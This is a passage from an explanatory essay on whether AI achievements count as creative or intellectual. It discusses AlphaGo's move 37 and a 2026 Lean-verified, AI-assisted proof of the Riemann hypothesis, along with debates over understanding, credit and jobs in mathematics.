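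Lee thought more highly of AlphaGo after seeing a move he could not have predicted, but Kasparov became less impressed with Deep Blue in 1996 when he learned the calculation behind its pawn sacrifice. One of AlphaGo's engineers, who knew from the start how it worked, called it "really a very, very simple program". Dean largely agrees, in that the team combined existing methods at a very large scale. Lee now sounds more reserved. According to the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), he said in a July 2026 lecture that people set the direction and the philosophy, while AI has overwhelming ability in limited areas.

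Fan Hui, a professional Go player who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, calls move 37 "a moment of inspiration" in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, and says that the program's decisions are free of human tradition and teaching. The second claim is too strong for this version of AlphaGo, because the imitation policy that guided the search toward certain moves first had learned only from human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

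In Boden's terms, move 37 was exploration, because it broke no rule of Go and left AlphaGo's own rules unchanged. But if the relevant rules are those of good human play, it looks more like transformation. Another Korean professional, Song Taegon, said during the match that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. The players themselves made this change to their ideas about good play.

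### Product, process or intention

Someone who judges creativity by the product alone has little reason to deny that AlphaGo was creative. Move 37 was new to professional play, it surprised experts, and another program confirmed its value. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a player found the move by search or by intuition. But if a cat had knocked a stone onto the same point, nobody would call the cat creative. Someone judging by the product therefore also needs evidence that the maker can do it again. There is some for AlphaGo, since commentators found several of its moves in the match inventive.

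Others look at the process. Brendan Dixon argues on Mind Matters that AlphaGo showed no more creative insight in its winning move than in its ordinary ones. But the same brain produced Lee's move 78 and his routine replies, so sharing a source with routine moves doesn't make a move uncreative. For an ordinary AlphaGo move, the search's best choice is also what people usually play. At move 37 the two differed, and the program followed the search. That is modest originality, but it is more than retrieving a move from a database.

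Bringsjord objects that Go is intrinsically easy, since anyone can define perfect play and an algorithm for it exists. But a tree of 10³⁶⁰ positions is no more searchable in practice than Block's table of conversations, and we can learn very little about how AlphaGo played from a method that nobody could ever run. The objection would also disqualify Lee, because the same algorithm would find his move 78. It works better against a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game. Calling that program's moves creative would be odd, because it never has to judge which moves are worth looking at.

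Intention is the hardest standard for a search program to meet. AlphaGo was set up to win. Nothing in its search favoured originality, and the bonus for familiar moves worked against it. The engineers deserve credit for the method, but they did not intend move 37 and could not have planned it. But Lee presumably played move 78 to win the game, not to be original. If trying to win is enough, AlphaGo at least made a move that served that goal. If the maker must also care about winning, or feel something on finding the move, then the standard is Jefferson's demand for felt emotion, which no move on a Go board could satisfy.

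Intention matters more in a poem than in a Go move, because readers often take a poem as something a person meant to tell them. But a wish to be original is easy to imitate and worth little by itself. DeepMind could have reversed the bonus in AlphaGo's search so that the program preferred moves people rarely make. It would then have been aiming for originality, and it would probably have lost to Lee Sedol.

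## Does a proof that no one understands count as an intellectual achievement?

Go players could work out the purpose of move 37 by following the rest of the game. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was harder to understand. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of computer code that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain from beginning to end. By the next day, other mathematicians were sure it was correct.

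The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called the proof "perhaps the most momentous event" in the history of modern mathematics. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that it gives people no insight. They disagree less than it seems, because Yates was mostly judging how good AI has become at mathematics, while De Toffoli and Duede were asking what people gain from the proof. Whether the theorem is true is a third question, and the easiest to answer.

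### From May to November 2026

In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems Erdős posed, so it was reasonable to ask how well it would do on others. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The equations describe how fluids move, and the new result was that a smooth flow can break down.

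On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

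The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for the primes up to *x* is never more than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π, once *x* is above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. Riemann stated the hypothesis differently in 1859, when he conjectured that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians have since published hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true, so the proof also confirmed those results.

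### How a computer checks 17 million lines

A *formal proof* is a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Here is a complete one, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The theorem is on the first two lines, and the proof follows the word "by". `Even a` means that *a* = *m* + *m* for some whole number *m*. The next two lines name the halves of *a* and *b*, and the last line gives *m* + *n* as half of the sum. `omega` is a small program that fills in the arithmetic. Lean expands all this into elementary steps, and its *kernel*, a small trusted program, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

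The kernel can't tell whether `Even` means what everyone else means by it. If someone had defined it so that every number counted as even, the proof could still pass, but it would be worthless. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in formal proof, therefore published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI has written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that he did so eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November:

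1. **Is the formal statement the real one?** Yes. Alpöge and Claude used the statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so the provers had no chance to choose a convenient wording.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
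4. **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

Proof checkers can accept incorrect proofs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a false "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing odd ones by three times themselves plus one, you always reach 1. The refutation relied on a bug, but Lean and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, are more reliable because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

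*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) noted that a few of the longest checks were still running on 22 November. Four days later, a shorter version of the proof passed all six kernels used in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The theorem is true, and mathematicians have better reason to believe it than to believe many results that a couple of referees have read.

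Lean guarantees only what is written in Lean. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the written one. Readers therefore can't rely on Lean's check to confirm the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

### How long is the proof?

Most people heard that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Alpöge had written in his announcement that a version in ordinary language was even longer, and that it would be wrong to post such "slop". On 23 November he said on X that the number was a joke, writing, "I find big number extremely hilarious" (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

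Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. But VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026) connects that figure with a different project, on a physics problem known as Yang-Mills existence, and describes it as another of Alpöge's jokes. The length of the written version is therefore uncertain, but the Lean code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no comments.

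Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein gives its length as about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one, which is less than 1/200 the length of the original. Most of the original's 17 million lines were therefore padding, as Alpöge had guessed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check a theorem whose published proof, from 1995, takes up about 130 journal pages and relies on much earlier work. Line counts like these are a poor guide for anyone who judges work by the effort behind it.

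### How capable is the solver?

Sceptics can try to explain AI's results in mathematics by saying that it is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Some counterexamples do need little more than brute-force search. Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer look for an exception, and it found one:

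27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

If AI were succeeding this way, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results, but they don't. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) puts their share at about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human ones. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

These counts answer the charge as people usually make it, but they are only a rough guide to how the machines work. A counterexample can take a lot of insight. The Navier-Stokes result is a counterexample to the idea that smooth flows always stay smooth, and nobody could have found it by simulating one flow after another, because a simulation can suggest that a flow is about to break down but can't prove it. A proof also doesn't always take insight. In 2016 three computer scientists settled a question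 about Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a 200-terabyte proof that was almost entirely a record of cases a computer had checked.

The best evidence of Claude's ability is one of its ideas. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on certain curves. His method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting a repeated zero as many times as it repeats. If you can build a polynomial of degree *d* that has a zero repeated *m* times at each of the *N* points, then *N* × *m* is at most *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For a given *d*, a larger *m* gives a tighter limit on *N*.

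This doesn't carry over to the prime numbers, because nobody knew what it would mean for a whole number to have a repeated zero. Alpöge had an approach that worked in a simplified setting. In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits Claude with the suggestion that made it work beyond that setting. The suggestion was to imitate the repetition with a chain of *theta lifts*, a standard way to carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another, and to make the chain as long as the square root of the range of numbers. For primes up to a million, the chain has a thousand lifts. Alpöge predicted that the idea would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

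Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge, a number theorist who says he guided the two of them to the right starting point before Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. The proof therefore shows what a model can do with an expert's help. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's reporting.

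No one could have trained a model on the answer to this problem, because no one knew the answer. AI companies also did not pick the problem after finding that their models could solve it, as people had suspected with earlier results. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035.

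Yates concludes that AI has overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That is hard to dispute for finding proofs, but mathematicians also choose questions and invent definitions, and Alpöge himself thinks the difficulty of the proof is a sign that the field still lacks the right concepts. Proofs are also unusually easy to test, because a model that writes Lean code can learn at once whether each attempt is valid. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. If he is right, the result is much weaker evidence of AI's ability in work where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good.

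### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. They showed that every map must contain at least one of a list of fewer than 2,000 local arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour. So there is no smallest such map, and therefore no such map at all.

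In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, and argued that accepting it meant relying on something like an experiment. Formal proof has largely resolved the worry about trust. Georges Gonthier had completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem by 2005. Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998 that the greengrocer's way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote the proof out formally, finishing in 2014.

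In 1976, Appel and Haken had the ideas and understood why checking a finite list would prove the theorem, so hardly anyone credited the computer with mathematical ability. But with the Riemann hypothesis, Claude supplied many of the ideas as well as the steps, and people have had to work out afterwards what those ideas were.

Alpöge expects his proof to become far simpler, "likely immediately", but the four-colour theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check by hand, and when Gonthier finished, nobody had found a proof that didn't need a computer. But the four-colour proof is long because it has so many separate cases, while Alpöge's argument draws on much of modern number theory, where mathematicians are used to finding shorter proofs. His proof has already shrunk much faster than the four-colour proof did.

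### What do people want from a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede say that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe something without taking anyone's word for it. A mathematician can go through it alone, be convinced, and come away with ideas to use elsewhere. They think a proof must be intelligible and shareable, and that code only a computer can follow meets neither requirement.

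Mathematicians rarely meet this ideal, as De Toffoli and Duede partly concede. They trust colleagues for tools from other fields. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills well over ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has read them all. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, though they have to trust the checkers.

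De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger as an account of what makes a proof valuable than as a definition of "proof". If a proof has to be understood, then Alpöge's code was not a proof on 20 November but will become one when somebody understands it, even if the code stays the same. It is simpler to say that the code was a proof from the start but explained very little.

Buzzard put the complaint more modestly. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A small theorem shows what he means. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. You can prove this by checking that it holds for 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². You can also draw a square of *n* by *n* dots and notice that the next odd number is exactly how many dots you need for an L-shaped border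 that makes the next square. Both proofs are valid, but most people feel they know why the theorem is true only after they see the second.

An argument that people can read may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. One Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), wanted the story to be about human achievement and preferred Masullo's draft to "something inscrutable". About eight hours later, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that a crucial step amounted to assuming the hypothesis, so the draft did not prove it, although readers could follow much of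 the argument.

In a lecture in the summer of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that his profession should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results, checking them, and giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". On 20 November he ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last, though this doesn't imply a lower opinion of the machine that found it.

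People valued understanding in mathematics before machines could outdo mathematicians at finding proofs. Valuing it now could look like the AI effect, with mathematicians deciding that proving theorems never mattered much because machines can do it. But Tymoczko complained about unreadable proofs in 1979, and in 1994 the mathematician William Thurston argued that the purpose of his field was to advance human understanding, and regretted that people got little credit for explaining things.

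People began trying to understand the Riemann proof at once, mostly with AI's help. Within two days Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps he took on trust. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis, though its result still depends on three published theorems. The proof was therefore already helping people find new results, which is one of the things De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because AI dwells on trivial steps and rushes past the interesting ones.

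Mathematicians have also honoured people whose work they could not yet follow. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, filled notebooks with thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs, and others spent decades proving them. Mathematicians recognised his achievement before those proofs were complete. By the same standard, finding the Riemann proof was already an intellectual achievement on 20 November, and explaining it properly will be another.

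### Credit, cost and jobs

Many mathematicians were angry for reasons that have little to do with whether the proofs are good, including who gets credit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Alpöge on the same problem. Their work built on a program by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. theHigherGeometer complained that OpenAI had not properly cited the people behind the whole approach. Credit also matters for judging how capable a model is, because if it reuses other people's ideas, part of the achievement is theirs.

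The work of explaining a machine's proof usually falls on someone else. OpenAI had offered to let Buckmaster write the article about its result, which theHigherGeometer thought left him with a "monumental and thankless effort" that OpenAI's own staff should have made. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the company and said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) replied by imagining what would have happened if G. H. Hardy had asked his protégé Ramanujan who wanted all those bizarre identities. Aaronson still thinks that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better and try to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

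The fear of losing jobs is the most personal of these objections. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk that Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for Axiom, gave at Berkeley two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement. He told about 150 students and staff that the students might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". They responded angrily and asked so many questions that he could hardly get through a slide. Aaronson had already written that he never again expected to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to. Someone can resent all this and still think highly of the machines, since the fear makes sense only if they are good at mathematics.
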